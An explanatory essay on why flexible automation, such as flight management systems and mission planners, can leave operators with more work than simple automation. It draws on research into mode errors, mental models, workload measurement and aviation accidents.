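# Why flexible automation can give its operator more work than simple automation

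## Simple automation, flexible automation and the operator

Automation means using a machine to do all or part of a task. Almost every automatic system has an operator, the person who sets it, watches it and is responsible for what it does. How much work the operator has left depends on how much the machine does and how many different things it can do.

A thermostat is about as simple as automation gets. It switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, and the operator only has to set the temperature. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a more flexible kind of automation, mission-planning software for unmanned military aircraft. In principle, the design lets a mission leader give the software a goal, a full or partial plan, or a list of things to do or avoid, although the prototypes handled only plans and things to do. In an early prototype, the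 leader could make as few as five selections (a type of mission, such as an attack on an enemy airfield, plus a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous) and leave everything else to the planner. The leader could instead open up each part of the plan and choose the aircraft, the formation and the legs of the route step by step.

The thermostat is simple automation because it does a fixed task in a fixed way, with a fixed division of work between person and machine. The planner is flexible automation because its tasks, its methods or the division of work can change during use. For a job both kinds of automation can do, the operator may have a higher workload with the flexible system than with the simple one, even if both are easier than doing the job by hand. An operator who does not know what the extra options do cannot safely ignore them, and choosing among them takes thought.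 The higher workload is a paradox because the flexible system is more capable, and an operator who could ignore its extra options could run it as though it were a simple one.

An airline crew can fly an approach with flexible automation, by programming the whole approach into the flight management computer in advance, or with simpler automatic functions that hold a heading or an altitude. According to *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a review of flight-deck automation, programming in advance lowers workload to some extent. But if air traffic control changes the landing instructions late, the crew must either rework the program during one of the busiest parts of the flight or switch to a lower level of automation. The review cites a survey of 5,879 pilots in 12 countries, where between 35% and 64% of the pilots in each country thought crews should avoid reprogramming the computer under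 high workload. One guideline in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation agency's design standard, is that automation should not increase the demand for conscious thought.

### Three comparisons

Whether automation raises or lowers workload depends on what it replaces. Suppose a job has hypothetical workload scores of 70 when done by hand, 30 with simple automation and 45 with flexible automation. Switching to flexible automation would lower the workload by 25 points for an operator who had worked by hand, but raise it by 15 points for one who had used simple automation. Both operators could describe the change accurately and still seem to disagree if a reader overlooked what each had used before.

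Simple automation usually reduces workload compared with manual work. *User Centered Design (VII)* summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 studies, in which more automation went with better performance and lower workload, but also with weaker situation awareness and manual skills. However, *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human-Machine System Performance* (2014) cites an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which operators could not forget a fully automated task, because it became an extra monitoring task.

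Flexible automation can also lighten manual work, since the operator hands over whole tasks instead of spelling out each step. Miller concedes that delegation can cause more work than it saves, as anyone who has managed a poorly trained or mismatched subordinate knows. Delegation interfaces let operators hand over tasks at whatever level of detail they choose. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* presents these interfaces as a way to improve performance while keeping workload manageable, which is a weaker claim than saying they keep workload as low as simple automation would.

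The paradox is only about flexible automation compared with simple automation. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the US National Academies, gives a general reason to expect extra work. Programmable automation brings significant workload because a person has to set it up and control it under different conditions at different times. The review also notes that operators who decide when to change the division of work can have more manual work as a result, and are sometimes too busy to make the change.

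Simple automation often covers only part of a job, and the operator has to do the rest by hand. That hand work may take more effort than managing a flexible system would. A fair comparison therefore has to include all of the operator's work, including whatever the simple system leaves undone.

### Two kinds of flexibility

A system can be flexible in how its operator may use it, or in how it may select its own behavior. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) gives an example of flexible use, a flight to photograph a target. The operator can issue the single command "Overfly Target" and let the planning software pick the aircraft and the route. The operator can also command the main stages separately, first getting an aircraft airborne and then sending it to the target. At the lowest level, the operator specifies every waypoint.

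Miller adds a separate choice of how much authority the software has, with seven levels. At the top level, the software acts without reporting back. Further down, it acts unless the operator overrides it, or waits for approval, or only recommends, and at the bottom it has no authority. Each stage of the flight can have its own level, so four stages allow 7⁴ = 2,401 arrangements, not counting choices about the route. Operators don't weigh all of these, but they have to know which one is in force.

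Flexible automation, by contrast, changes what it does without an instruction. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes systems that take on more or less of the work in real time when, for example, the operator's performance drops or workload rises. The National Academies give the example of the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of a fighter aircraft when it detects an imminent crash into terrain.

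Automation is called adaptable if the operator decides when the division of work changes, and adaptive if the system decides. *What to Automate* (2013) describes an aircraft autopilot as adaptable because the pilot can adjust the level of automation at any time. Usage varies, and Miller calls the planning software "adaptive" even though its operator does the choosing.

Adaptable automation gives the operator decisions to make, while adaptive automation takes some of those decisions away but requires the operator to keep track of a machine whose behaviour may have changed since they last checked it. The National Academies cite a 2021 review by Calhoun, which drew on a limited body of research and found that adaptable systems generally did better than adaptive ones on workload, performance and user preference. Many systems impose both burdens. For example, after the operator gives the command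 "Overfly Target", the planner chooses the route, and the operator may still need to know which route it chose.

Flexibility is also distinct from the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does. The degree is higher when the machine acts more independently and when it takes over later steps in the chain from sensing to acting. A thermostat has a high degree of automation for its one small task but almost no flexibility. The meta-analysis of 18 studies examined the degree of automation, so its finding that workload falls as automation increases does not show whether workload rises with flexibility.

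### What the operator does and has to know

Engineers call the operator's job in systems like these supervisory control. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, describes a computer between the person and the process that makes the moment-to-moment adjustments while the person supervises it. Sheridan lists six functions for which the supervisor needs support: planning, teaching (giving commands), monitoring, discovering when the computer has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. Planning and teaching take one turn of a dial with a thermostat, but with the mission planner they include decisions about aircraft, routes and authority, and monitoring means checking the flight against all of those decisions.

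The operator predicts what the system will do using a mental model, a set of beliefs about how the system works. Such a model can consist of if–then rules, and for a thermostat one or two are enough. Sheridan measures knowledge in bits, as the drop in uncertainty between having no idea which state holds and having a definite belief. With four equally likely states, a definite belief amounts to log₂ 4 = 2 bits of knowledge, and with sixteen it amounts to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The measure doesn't depend on whether the belief is true, so Sheridan pairs it with calibration, the match between what a person believes and what is true. When there are more possible states, the operator needs more knowledge to identify the right one and has more ways to be definite and wrong. Modes, settings that change how the system responds to the same input, are a common source of such errors.

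### Measuring workload and awareness

Workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up, so one hard decision can add more workload than ten routine button presses. The best-known measure is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA traces to Sandra Hart's work at its Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After a task, the operator rates six factors: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Each rating becomes a number from 0 to 100.

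The procedure in the manual from NASA then asks which factors mattered most. The operator goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six factors and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a factor wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight. If *r* is a factor's rating and *w* its weight, the overall score is

W = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15

An operator might rate mental demand 80 (weight 5), time pressure 60 (4), effort 50 (3), frustration 40 (2), performance 30 (1) and physical demand 10 (0). The weighted ratings add up to 900, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of 60. The separate ratings are worth keeping because a new system may reduce physical demand while increasing mental demand, which the overall score can hide.

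Ratings depend on how well people judge their own effort. Researchers can avoid this problem by adding a secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, which the operator does only when the main task allows. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task leaves little spare capacity. But the secondary task also adds work and may change how the operator handles the main one.

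Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. A pilot may see that the altitude reading is falling, understand that the aircraft is below its planned path, and foresee that it will reach the next ridge too low. To measure awareness, researchers pause a simulation, ask the operator what is going on, and compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. Endsley ran two studies of this technique in *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* and found that the interruptions were not intrusive. Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier, but someone who has missed a warning has no reason to give a low rating.

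An operator's workload can rise without a gain in awareness. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, measured both in 24 US Army aviators during four sessions of a multitasking simulation with adaptive automation. Displays that showed the automation's state and reasons raised workload, but the aviators understood and anticipated events less well with them. The aviators kept a better understanding of the situation when they could accept or decline a handover than when the system forced it on them.

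### Bainbridge's ironies

The modern form of the problem comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial process control. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, chiefly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Both jobs increase the understanding an operator needs. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may be a novice again when a fault occurs. Operators also learn how a plant behaves by controlling it. Manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no such time. Even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. A takeover usually means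 that something has gone wrong and calls for unusual actions, so Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs more skill than average and a lighter workload. The most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the largest investment in training.

Bainbridge was mainly concerned with how much the machine does, but the paper, which draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment, also touches on flexible automation. In a study by Ephrath, performance was worse with computer help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's as well. Chu and Rouse tried having a computer take over decisions once one task was waiting if the operator was controlling by hand, or three if an autopilot was. For such schemes, Bainbridge repeats a condition from Enstrom and Rouse, that the operator needs to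 know what work the computer has taken on and what methods it is using. Without this knowledge, the operator is in much the same position as a member of a human team that has never settled who does what. An operator can learn a fixed division of work once, but has to keep finding out who is doing what if it changes during use.

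## What a flexible system requires its operator to know

David Woods, Nadine Sarter and their colleagues at Ohio State University studied airline cockpits and operating rooms in the early 1990s and concluded that operators need to know more to run flexible machines. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, Sarter and Woods (1993) wrote that flexibility has drawbacks, an idea Woods had already used in the title of a paper, *The Price of Flexibility*.

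A designer who wants a machine to do a job in several ways usually gives it several modes. The operator has to choose the mode that suits the situation, and so needs to know how each one works, when to use it and how to switch smoothly between them. The operator also has to know which mode is active, or the machine's next action will be hard to predict. More modes therefore give the operator more to learn and keep track of, and choosing and tracking them also takes time.

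Airliners of the period had a flight management system, a set of computers that could plan a route and steer the aircraft along it. The system gave pilots at least five ways to change altitude. For example, they could type a whole descent path into a keyboard unit, or dial a target altitude into a separate panel and select a simpler mode. To use all five, a pilot had to know how each would affect the aircraft's speed and rate of descent, and where the cockpit displays showed which one was active.

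The first step of the argument is the least secure, because a machine can gain abilities without gaining modes, as a thermostat does when its maker widens the temperature range. Sarter and Woods write only that flexibility tends to multiply modes. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) give some reasons for this in *Behind Human Error*. Software makes it easy to put several virtual devices into one box, and a manufacturer can then sell the same box to operating rooms and nursing homes. Designers also tend to overlook the burden on the operator. According to the aviation journalist Learmount, a review by the US aviation regulator implied that manufacturers and airlines had not adequately considered the effect of giving pilots automation to manage.

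Woods distinguished flexibility that widens what people can do from flexibility that only burdens them. Sarter and Woods's studies contain examples of both. In a flight simulator, 79% of experienced pilots used the quick panel for a climb soon after takeoff, when they needed to keep their eyes up. For an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, when they had more time, 79% programmed the computer instead. Having both methods let them choose one that suited each task. But their airline also used three slightly different versions of the flight computer's software, which did not all have the same format for entering an altitude restriction. Pilots had to learn the differences but gained no new ability from them. In a survey, pilots made 54 reports of trouble entering data, many of them about these differences.

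### Counting the configurations

A controller that is either on or off has two possible transitions, on to off and off to on. A system with *n* configurations has *n*(*n* − 1) possible transitions, because each configuration could change into any of the others. A hypothetical system with four modes, in each of which it can either wait for approval or act alone, has 4 × 2 = 8 configurations and 8 × 7 = 56 possible transitions. A fifth mode would raise these figures to 10 and 90.

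The operator may have to learn much less than that. If mode and authority are independent, "ask first" means the same thing in every mode. The operator can then learn six facts, one for each of the four modes and two authority settings, instead of eight configurations. The difference is greater in larger systems. Miller's seven levels of authority over four stages of a flight allow 2,401 arrangements, but an operator could work them all out from 11 facts, one for each level and one for each stage.

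A system is easier to learn when its mode and authority settings are independent, but the operator still has just as much to track. By Sheridan's measure, knowing which of eight equally likely configurations is active takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Tracking the two settings separately takes the same total, 2 bits for the mode and 1 for the authority setting.

Exceptions reduce the saving by giving the operator more facts to learn. Suppose a sensor fault makes the system drop from "act alone" to "ask first" in mode D, but not in A, B or C. The operator now has seven facts to learn. A second exception would make eight, as many as there are configurations. The operator may also go months without a sensor fault, with little chance to learn the exception from experience. Designers can limit exceptions by basing the system on a model of the task that the operator shares.

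The Boeing 737-300, the aircraft in Sarter and Woods's studies, had an exception of this kind. Pilots could normally leave one mode by selecting another. But once the approach mode had locked on to the radio beams that guide an aircraft to the runway, selecting another mode no longer worked. In one incident, air traffic control told a crew on final descent to hold their altitude and turn 90 degrees. The pilots tried the altitude-hold mode and the heading mode, but neither engaged. They eventually turned off all the automatic flight systems.

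### When a simplified mental model is good enough

Nobody needs to know everything about a machine to use it safely. Thermostat users, for example, can ignore the wiring because it doesn't affect what they do. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a formal method for finding which details an operator can ignore, described in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*. Its four elements are the machine's behaviour, the task, the interface and the user model, which is a precise description of what the operator believes about the machine.

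The analyst describes the machine and the user model as sets of states, with events that lead from one state to another, then starts both in matching states and follows every possible sequence of events. A simplified model is good enough if it never predicts the wrong response to an event that matters for the task. It can fail in three ways: the operator may think the machine is in one condition when it is in another, expect a response that never comes, or be surprised by a change that the model leaves out.

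The operator can treat two machine states as one only if both the difference between them does not matter for the task and any event that matters leads from the two states to states that the operator can also treat as one.

Suppose the operator of the four-mode system only needs to know whether it will act without approval. As long as the two settings are independent, the operator can ignore the modes and use a model with two states, "ask first" and "act alone". With the sensor-fault exception, a fault in "act alone" has a different effect in mode D than in the other modes, so the operator has to split "act alone" into two states. The operator also has to split "ask first", because the mode determines which of those two states the system enters when it is switched to "act alone". The exception adds only one fact to remember, but it doubles the number of states the operator has to distinguish,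 from two to four.

One of Degani and Heymann's examples is a pilot's report of a missed altitude. The autopilot was levelling the aircraft off at the end of a climb when the first officer dialled in a new target of 24,000 feet. This cancelled the level-off, and the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. No warning sounded, and the climb was so gentle that neither pilot noticed until air traffic control asked for their altitude, which was 28,500 feet. A pilot could fly for years with a mental model in which the autopilot always levels off at the selected altitude. To be good enough, that model would need one more state, in which the aircraft climbs with nothing set to stop it.

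In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe formal verification as a way to prove mathematically that a suitably scaled model of a system has or lacks a desirable property. Such a proof can establish the minimum an operator must know, but not that real operators know it or will remember it when they need it.

### What pilots knew about their flight computers

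Sarter and Woods used three methods to study what pilots knew about the automation. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds said that the automation still surprised them, and 45% said that it had modes and features they did not understand. Experience seemed to help. Among pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 67% disagreed that there were modes and features they did not understand, compared with 28% of those with fewer hours. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those who had had trouble may have been more likely to do so, so the percentages may not represent the airline's pilots as a whole.

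The pilots' descriptions of particular incidents are more informative. They made 38 reports about how the computer worked out and followed a vertical path, 28 about mode changes that they had not commanded, and 10 about the number of methods available for the same job. Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft, over 15 training sessions. The crews soon mastered the basic procedures, but even in the last sessions many pilots did not understand how the parts of the system worked together.

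In the third study, 20 airline pilots each flew a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their training. The flight included situations chosen to test their knowledge, and the researchers asked questions during quiet periods. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but the group did much worse on less common tasks.

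| Task or question | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on | 4 gave the full procedure; 16 left out disconnecting the throttle |
| Explain how to leave the approach mode after it has locked on | 3 knew all three ways and 3 knew two; 7 mixed right and wrong answers; 7 knew no way |
| Name the two throttle indications to expect during takeoff | 5 named both |
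| Give the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew it |

The takeoff question concerned a hidden effect of speed on the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots, the throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Four pilots gave the full procedure, but one of them did not know why the throttle had to be disconnected. Three of the other 16 realised what they had missed when the researchers asked about it directly. These three had the knowledge but had not applied it, which psychologists call inert knowledge.

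Some pilots were also unaware of the gaps. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Survey answers may understate the problem, because people cannot report a gap they have not noticed.

The simulator study provides good evidence that trained pilots did not fully understand a flexible system. It does not measure how much of the trouble came from the flexibility, because it had no comparison group flying a simpler cockpit, and pilots of simpler aircraft might also have gaps in their knowledge. *Behind Human Error* describes similar trouble with computerised equipment in operating rooms, and the problem in aviation continued after the early 1990s. A 2008 aviation safety report, *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation*, credited automation with substantial safety gains but warned that crews could still lose track of the active mode or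 misunderstand how it interacted with their own inputs.

### A mode error, step by step

A mode error is an action by the operator that would have been right if the system had been in a different mode. Such an error seems to have contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992.

Pilots could set the descent as an angle or as a vertical speed, and they entered either one through the same display. As Woods and colleagues reconstruct the accident from the investigation reports, the crew wanted to descend at 3.3 degrees and entered the digits 33. But the automation was in vertical-speed mode, where 33 meant 3,300 feet a minute. At an assumed ground speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent would have been about 800 feet a minute, so the crew had instructed the automation to descend roughly four times as fast as they intended. The two kinds of target looked almost the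 same on the display. The crew had less than a minute to catch the mistake and did not notice it.

Other factors contributed to the crash, but the same confusion had occurred before. A British Airways crew had flown an A320 in vertical-speed mode while believing they had selected an angle. A ground-proximity warning sounded in time for them to break off the approach. Another airline had two similar incidents on record.

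33 was a correct entry for the descent the Strasbourg crew apparently intended. They could have known exactly how both modes worked and still made this mistake, because they did not know which one was active. Operators who are taught more about each mode still need to keep checking which one is active.

### Whether operators need only the modes they use

Operators could avoid much of this burden by learning a few modes well and leaving the rest alone, and many do. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports that airline training managers said they taught a set of basic modes and that pilots learned the rest on the job. *Behind Human Error* reports that heart-surgery teams used only some of the menu options on a new patient-monitoring computer during their first three months with it. In the 737-300 survey, pilots who did not understand some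 rarely used features said those features were not critically important.

By Degani and Heymann's test, these operators are right as long as no event that matters can take the system outside the modes they know. They can safely skip learning a feature that stays off until someone turns it on. The 737-300 had one that helped the aircraft reach a point at a required time, and a pilot who never used it had little reason to study it.

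Some modes, however, start without the operator selecting them. A 737-300 pilot could set a rate of climb so high that the aircraft began to lose too much speed. The automation would then switch to another mode to protect the airspeed, and the rate of climb could change sharply. A pilot who used only the first mode still needed to understand the second. In the simulator study, all six pilots in training and five of the 14 experienced pilots could not say what would happen in this case.

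A similar change contributed to the crash of another A320 at Bangalore in 1990. During the approach, the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier, the new selection activated a mode called open descent, which holds the engines at idle and controls speed by pitching the nose up or down. With the engines at idle, the aircraft could not keep both its selected speed and its approach path, and it sank below the path. Ten seconds before impact, the crew realised what had happened, but it was too late for the engines to recover.

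According to Woods and colleagues, an aircraft could enter open descent in at least five ways, and in three of them the pilot did not explicitly select it. Nobody can be certain what the pilot believed at the time, but deciding never to use open descent would not have kept the aircraft out of it. Pilots needed to know what could trigger the mode and how to recognise it once it was active.

Woods and Sarter found that automation is most likely to surprise its operator when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. Flight crews usually discovered the problem from the aircraft's movement rather than the displays, which left them less time to correct it. An operator who knows only a few modes has gaps in their mental model, and so depends heavily on good feedback.

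Unusual situations may call for a mode or procedure that the operator has never needed. If air traffic control tells a crew to turn at once to avoid a collision, the pilots have no time to try several ways of leaving the approach mode. Such emergencies are rare, so routine flying gives pilots little practice at handling them. Even in normal flight, two pilots who have learned different sets of modes may struggle to check each other's work.

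An operator who can always turn the automation off needs to know much less about its modes. The crew whose approach mode would not disengage could still turn everything off. But this option can have exceptions, as it did with the automatic throttle below 64 knots. The operator also has to notice the problem in time and still be able to do the job by hand, a skill that Bainbridge warned would fade without use.

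Some automatic functions act without the operator selecting them. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues trace two fatal crashes to the crews' inability to overcome the effects of MCAS, an automatic function that Boeing added to make the aircraft handle like an earlier 737. Pilots could not avoid MCAS by keeping to familiar modes. The accidents suggest that operators need to understand more than the functions they choose to use. They provide little evidence about the demands of flexibility, however, since even a simple aircraft could have a fixed function like this one.

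How much an operator needs to know therefore depends on how the modes are connected as well as how many there are. Someone who used only one mode of the four-mode system would need to know little more than the user of a simple machine, as long as the system never changed mode by itself and one button always returned control to the operator. If the system could change mode by itself, that person would also have to learn about each mode it could enter, even if they never selected it.

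## How the extra knowledge turns into extra work

The extra work comes from using a mental model of the machine to decide which method suits the moment, give the instruction and watch what follows. Remembering five ways to change altitude takes a pilot no effort while the aircraft is parked. A detailed model can even save work, because an operator who can predict what the machine will do next has less need to check it.

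Flight Safety Foundation's *Transition to Glass* (1999), a study of airline pilots moving to computerised cockpits, reprints an example from NASA's incident-reporting system. A pilot in training was flying with an instructor when a controller told them to cross a point 10 miles east of a radio beacon at 24,000 feet. The two discussed how to enter this in the flight computer, and the pilot decided to start descending at once and program the computer on the way down. The pilot had mistakenly set 10,000 feet in the flight guidance system. Both were looking down at the computer when the controller asked for their altitude. The aircraft was passing 22,000 feet, and they levelled off at 21,000.

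A pilot can also set the wrong altitude on a simple autopilot. In this case, the flexible system added a discussion and a programming task, which drew both pilots' attention away from the altimeter.

### Five kinds of work

Choosing an option takes effort when several would do. The operator has to compare how long each takes to set up, how well it fits the instruction and what will happen if the plan changes again. If one option is plainly right, having four others adds almost no work, so the number of options is a poor guide to how hard the choice is.

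To instruct a flexible system, the operator has to put an intention into terms the machine accepts. According to Woods and colleagues, airline pilots had to type entries on several display pages and remember the right format and place for each one. The operator of a simple system also gives instructions, but in the same way every time.

The operator has to track the system's state, including the active mode and its targets, for as long as the system is running. In a two-person cockpit, each pilot also has to know what the other has entered. Woods and colleagues point out that a pilot working through a computer gives the other pilot few clues about their actions or intentions.

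Checking results means comparing what happened with what the operator wanted. This was difficult with an automatic pump that Woods and colleagues studied, which delivered drugs to control blood pressure and heart rate during heart surgery. The pump did not display its mode, although the same fault could produce different alarm messages in different modes. When an alarm recurred, physicians found it very hard to tell whether any drug had flowed since the previous one. In several incidents, the pump delivered a drug while physicians thought it was off. They saw the patient's condition change and treated it successfully, but did not realise that the pump was the cause.

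Switching between levels of control means taking over a job the machine has half finished. In another report that the Flight Safety Foundation reprints, a co-pilot descending to 12,000 feet through heavy rain and turbulence had turned off the automatic throttle. The autopilot began to level the aircraft, but nothing added engine power, so the speed fell. The co-pilot did not immediately see why and disconnected the autopilot. The aircraft, still trimmed nose-down, sank to about 11,800 feet. To take over smoothly, the co-pilot needed to know both how to turn off the autopilot and what it was doing at that moment.

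### Costs in training and costs in use

Operators learn most of the modes, formats and procedures in training, where mistakes do little harm and no one has to fly an aircraft at the same time. The five kinds of work, however, recur whenever operators use the system. Practice should make choosing and instructing quicker, so an employer can spend more on training to reduce the work later. Practice helps less with tracking, because the active mode keeps changing.

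An operator who has half forgotten a procedure has to repeat some of the work of learning it in the middle of the job. The co-pilot in the rain had flown only six legs in six months and listed lack of practice among the causes of the incident, along with fatigue and a late instruction from air traffic control.

### A worked calculation

The following example uses figures invented for illustration. One operator supervises several robots, and each robot takes up some of the operator's attention every minute:

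attention per robot per minute = monitoring + choosing + (chance of intervention × time to intervene)

| | Monitoring | Choosing | Intervening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed automation | 5 seconds | 0 seconds | 0.10 × 20 = 2 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Flexible automation | 8 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.05 × 20 = 1 second | 12 seconds |

The flexible robots need help half as often, because the operator can pick a method that suits the conditions. This saves 1 second per robot per minute, but the extra monitoring and choosing add 6 seconds.

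With four robots, the flexible system takes 48 seconds of the operator's time each minute, and the fixed one takes 28. With eight robots, the fixed system takes 56 seconds, but the flexible one would need 96, more than the minute allows. The operator could manage at most five flexible robots or eight fixed ones. In the robot experiments described in the next section, larger teams also led to overload.

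The result changes if the fixed robots are badly suited to their surroundings and need help more often. If *p* is their chance of needing help in a given minute, the two systems take equal attention when

5 + 20*p* = 12, so *p* = 0.35

If the fixed system needs help in more than 35% of minutes, it takes more of the operator's time than the flexible one. A robot built for smooth warehouse floors might need help in 10% of minutes in a warehouse but in 50% on a building site. On the building site it would take 5 + 0.50 × 20 = 15 seconds of the operator's time per minute, compared with 12 for a flexible robot that coped as well as before. Flexible automation therefore creates more work only if the fixed system suits its conditions.

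The flexible robot might also need help on rough ground. If its chance of needing help is *q*, the break-even point becomes *p* = *q* + 0.30, so the fixed robot makes more work for its operator only if its own chance is more than 0.30 higher. Longer interventions favour the flexible robot. With the original chances of 0.10 and 0.05, the two systems would break even if each intervention took 120 seconds instead of 20.

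An operator can be overloaded in some minutes even when the average workload fits within a minute. Monitoring eight fixed robots takes 40 seconds, so one intervention fills the minute and two bring the total to 80 seconds. If the robots get into trouble independently of one another, the operator is overloaded in about 19% of minutes. Monitoring four flexible robots takes 44 seconds, and one intervention brings the total to 64. This also happens in about 19% of minutes, so four flexible robots overload the operator about as often as eight fixed ones.

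The calculation counts seconds, which are only a rough substitute for workload, and it assumes that the operator does one thing at a time.

### Why a competent operator may leave an aid unused

Writing a program just to multiply 28 by 34 would take more work than multiplying by hand, even though a computer multiplies far faster than a person. Kirlik (1993), in *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction*, applied this reasoning to aids, such as an autopilot, that an operator can switch on to take over part of a job. Programming, engaging and disengaging the aid all take work, which can outweigh the benefit.

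The analysis grew out of an experiment described in Kirlik's 1991 technical report of the same title. Young men from a university flew a simulated scout helicopter over partly forested country for 30 minutes at a time, scoring points for collecting cargo and engaging enemy craft. Five of them worked alone, so they also had to type orders to four other helicopters. The scout had an autopilot that could steer around trees to any point the operator marked on a map. Under autopilot, the scout could reach only 75% of its top manual speed and used more fuel. The experimenters expected the five to fly by hand, engage the autopilot whenever they had to type, and then take back control.

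None of the five operators turned on the autopilot specifically to type. Two used it almost all the time and one hardly at all. The other two used it part of the time, but were no more likely to have it on while typing than at other times. Engaging it took 5 to 10 seconds, and a typing session lasted only 5 to 15. Some orders were urgent, and a delay could lose the operator the use of a helicopter for the rest of the mission. If the operator stopped flying the scout in order to type, it coasted to a halt at the same altitude.

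Kirlik then calculated which strategy would have scored best. In the model, the autopilot earns 1 point a second. Flying by hand earns *M* points a second, but nothing while the operator types. Typing sessions last 10 seconds on average, with 40 seconds between them. Engaging the autopilot takes *T* seconds, and the operator loses *P* points for each of those seconds if an order is waiting. Disengaging it takes 1 second.

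These figures give formulas for the long-run score, assuming the operator earns nothing while disengaging the autopilot. The table applies them to an operator who flies 40% better than the autopilot (*M* = 1.4).

| Strategy | Points per second | *T* = 1, *P* = 0 | *T* = 8, *P* = 0 | *T* = 8, *P* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the autopilot | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always fly by hand | 40*M* / 50 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
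| Use the autopilot only while typing | (40*M* + 10 − *PT*) / (51 + *T*) | 1.27 | 1.12 | 0.44 |

The strategy the experimenters expected is the best if the autopilot takes 1 second to engage. At 8 seconds, roughly what it took in the experiment, that strategy loses its advantage even when there is no penalty for delay. If the penalty is high, it is by far the worst of the three. Kirlik found that with *P* = 5 the strategy was worth using only if the operator could engage the autopilot in a second or less.

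The better choice also depends on the pilot's skill, so a good pilot and a poor one could be right to choose differently. Flying by hand all the time beats using the autopilot all the time when 40*M*/50 is greater than 1, that is, when *M* is above 1.25. Kirlik concluded that the three operators who kept almost entirely to one method may have been acting appropriately. The two who used both seemed to fly by hand when they needed precision, since the map cursor was too coarse to place the scout exactly beside a piece of cargo.

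The model describes what a well-adapted operator would do, and Kirlik did not present it as an account of how these five people made their decisions. Nobody could measure *P* precisely, and five people are a small sample. The model also compares using an autopilot with flying by hand, while the paradox compares flexible automation with simple automation. The reasoning still applies because each option in a flexible system takes time and effort to set up. In a 1985 flight-simulation study that Kirlik cites, Berg and Sheridan also found that people were reluctant to engage an autopilot because the benefit wasn't worth the time and effort.

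Researchers call it disuse when people fail to use automation that would help them. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) lists dislike of gadgets and annoyance at false alarms among the causes of disuse. An unused autopilot may look like disuse to its designer, who might respond by training operators to use it more. In Kirlik's experiment, such training could have lowered the operators' scores, and a faster way to engage the autopilot would have been more useful.

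The length of a job also affects the balance, because a long flight gives the automation more time to make up for the work of programming it. The Flight Safety Foundation study reports that the US aviation regulator stopped Mesa Airlines from flying between Fort Worth and Houston, citing the workload that automation caused on so short a flight. A pilot of the older, simpler DC-9 wrote to a magazine that setting up that aircraft for the trip would take no more than 10 seconds. This was a boast rather than a measurement, but one buyer of the Embraer 145, a small regional jet, came to a similar view. It ordered its aircraft without flight management systems, chiefly because they kept pilots' heads down too long and brought no "payback" on short flights.

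### Clumsy automation

O'Hara and Higgins explain that designers often automate difficult or tedious tasks in the hope of lowering workload, so that operators can attend to the system as a whole. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, spent three years studying how automation affected crews at two airlines who flew the Boeing 757, a highly automated aircraft. In *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989), he reported that the pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about its effect on workload. In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, he concluded that such cockpits required less physical work but a great deal of planning, choosing and monitoring, and that total workload could go up or down.

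Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for systems that reduce work when the operator has little to do and add to it when the operator is busy. Suppose a flight has 100 minutes of cruising with a workload score of 30 and 20 minutes of approach with a score of 70. New automation lowers the cruise score to 20 and raises the approach score to 85. The average over the flight falls from about 37 to 31. A buyer who looked only at the average would see an improvement, but the crew would have more work during the approach, when they have the least capacity to spare.

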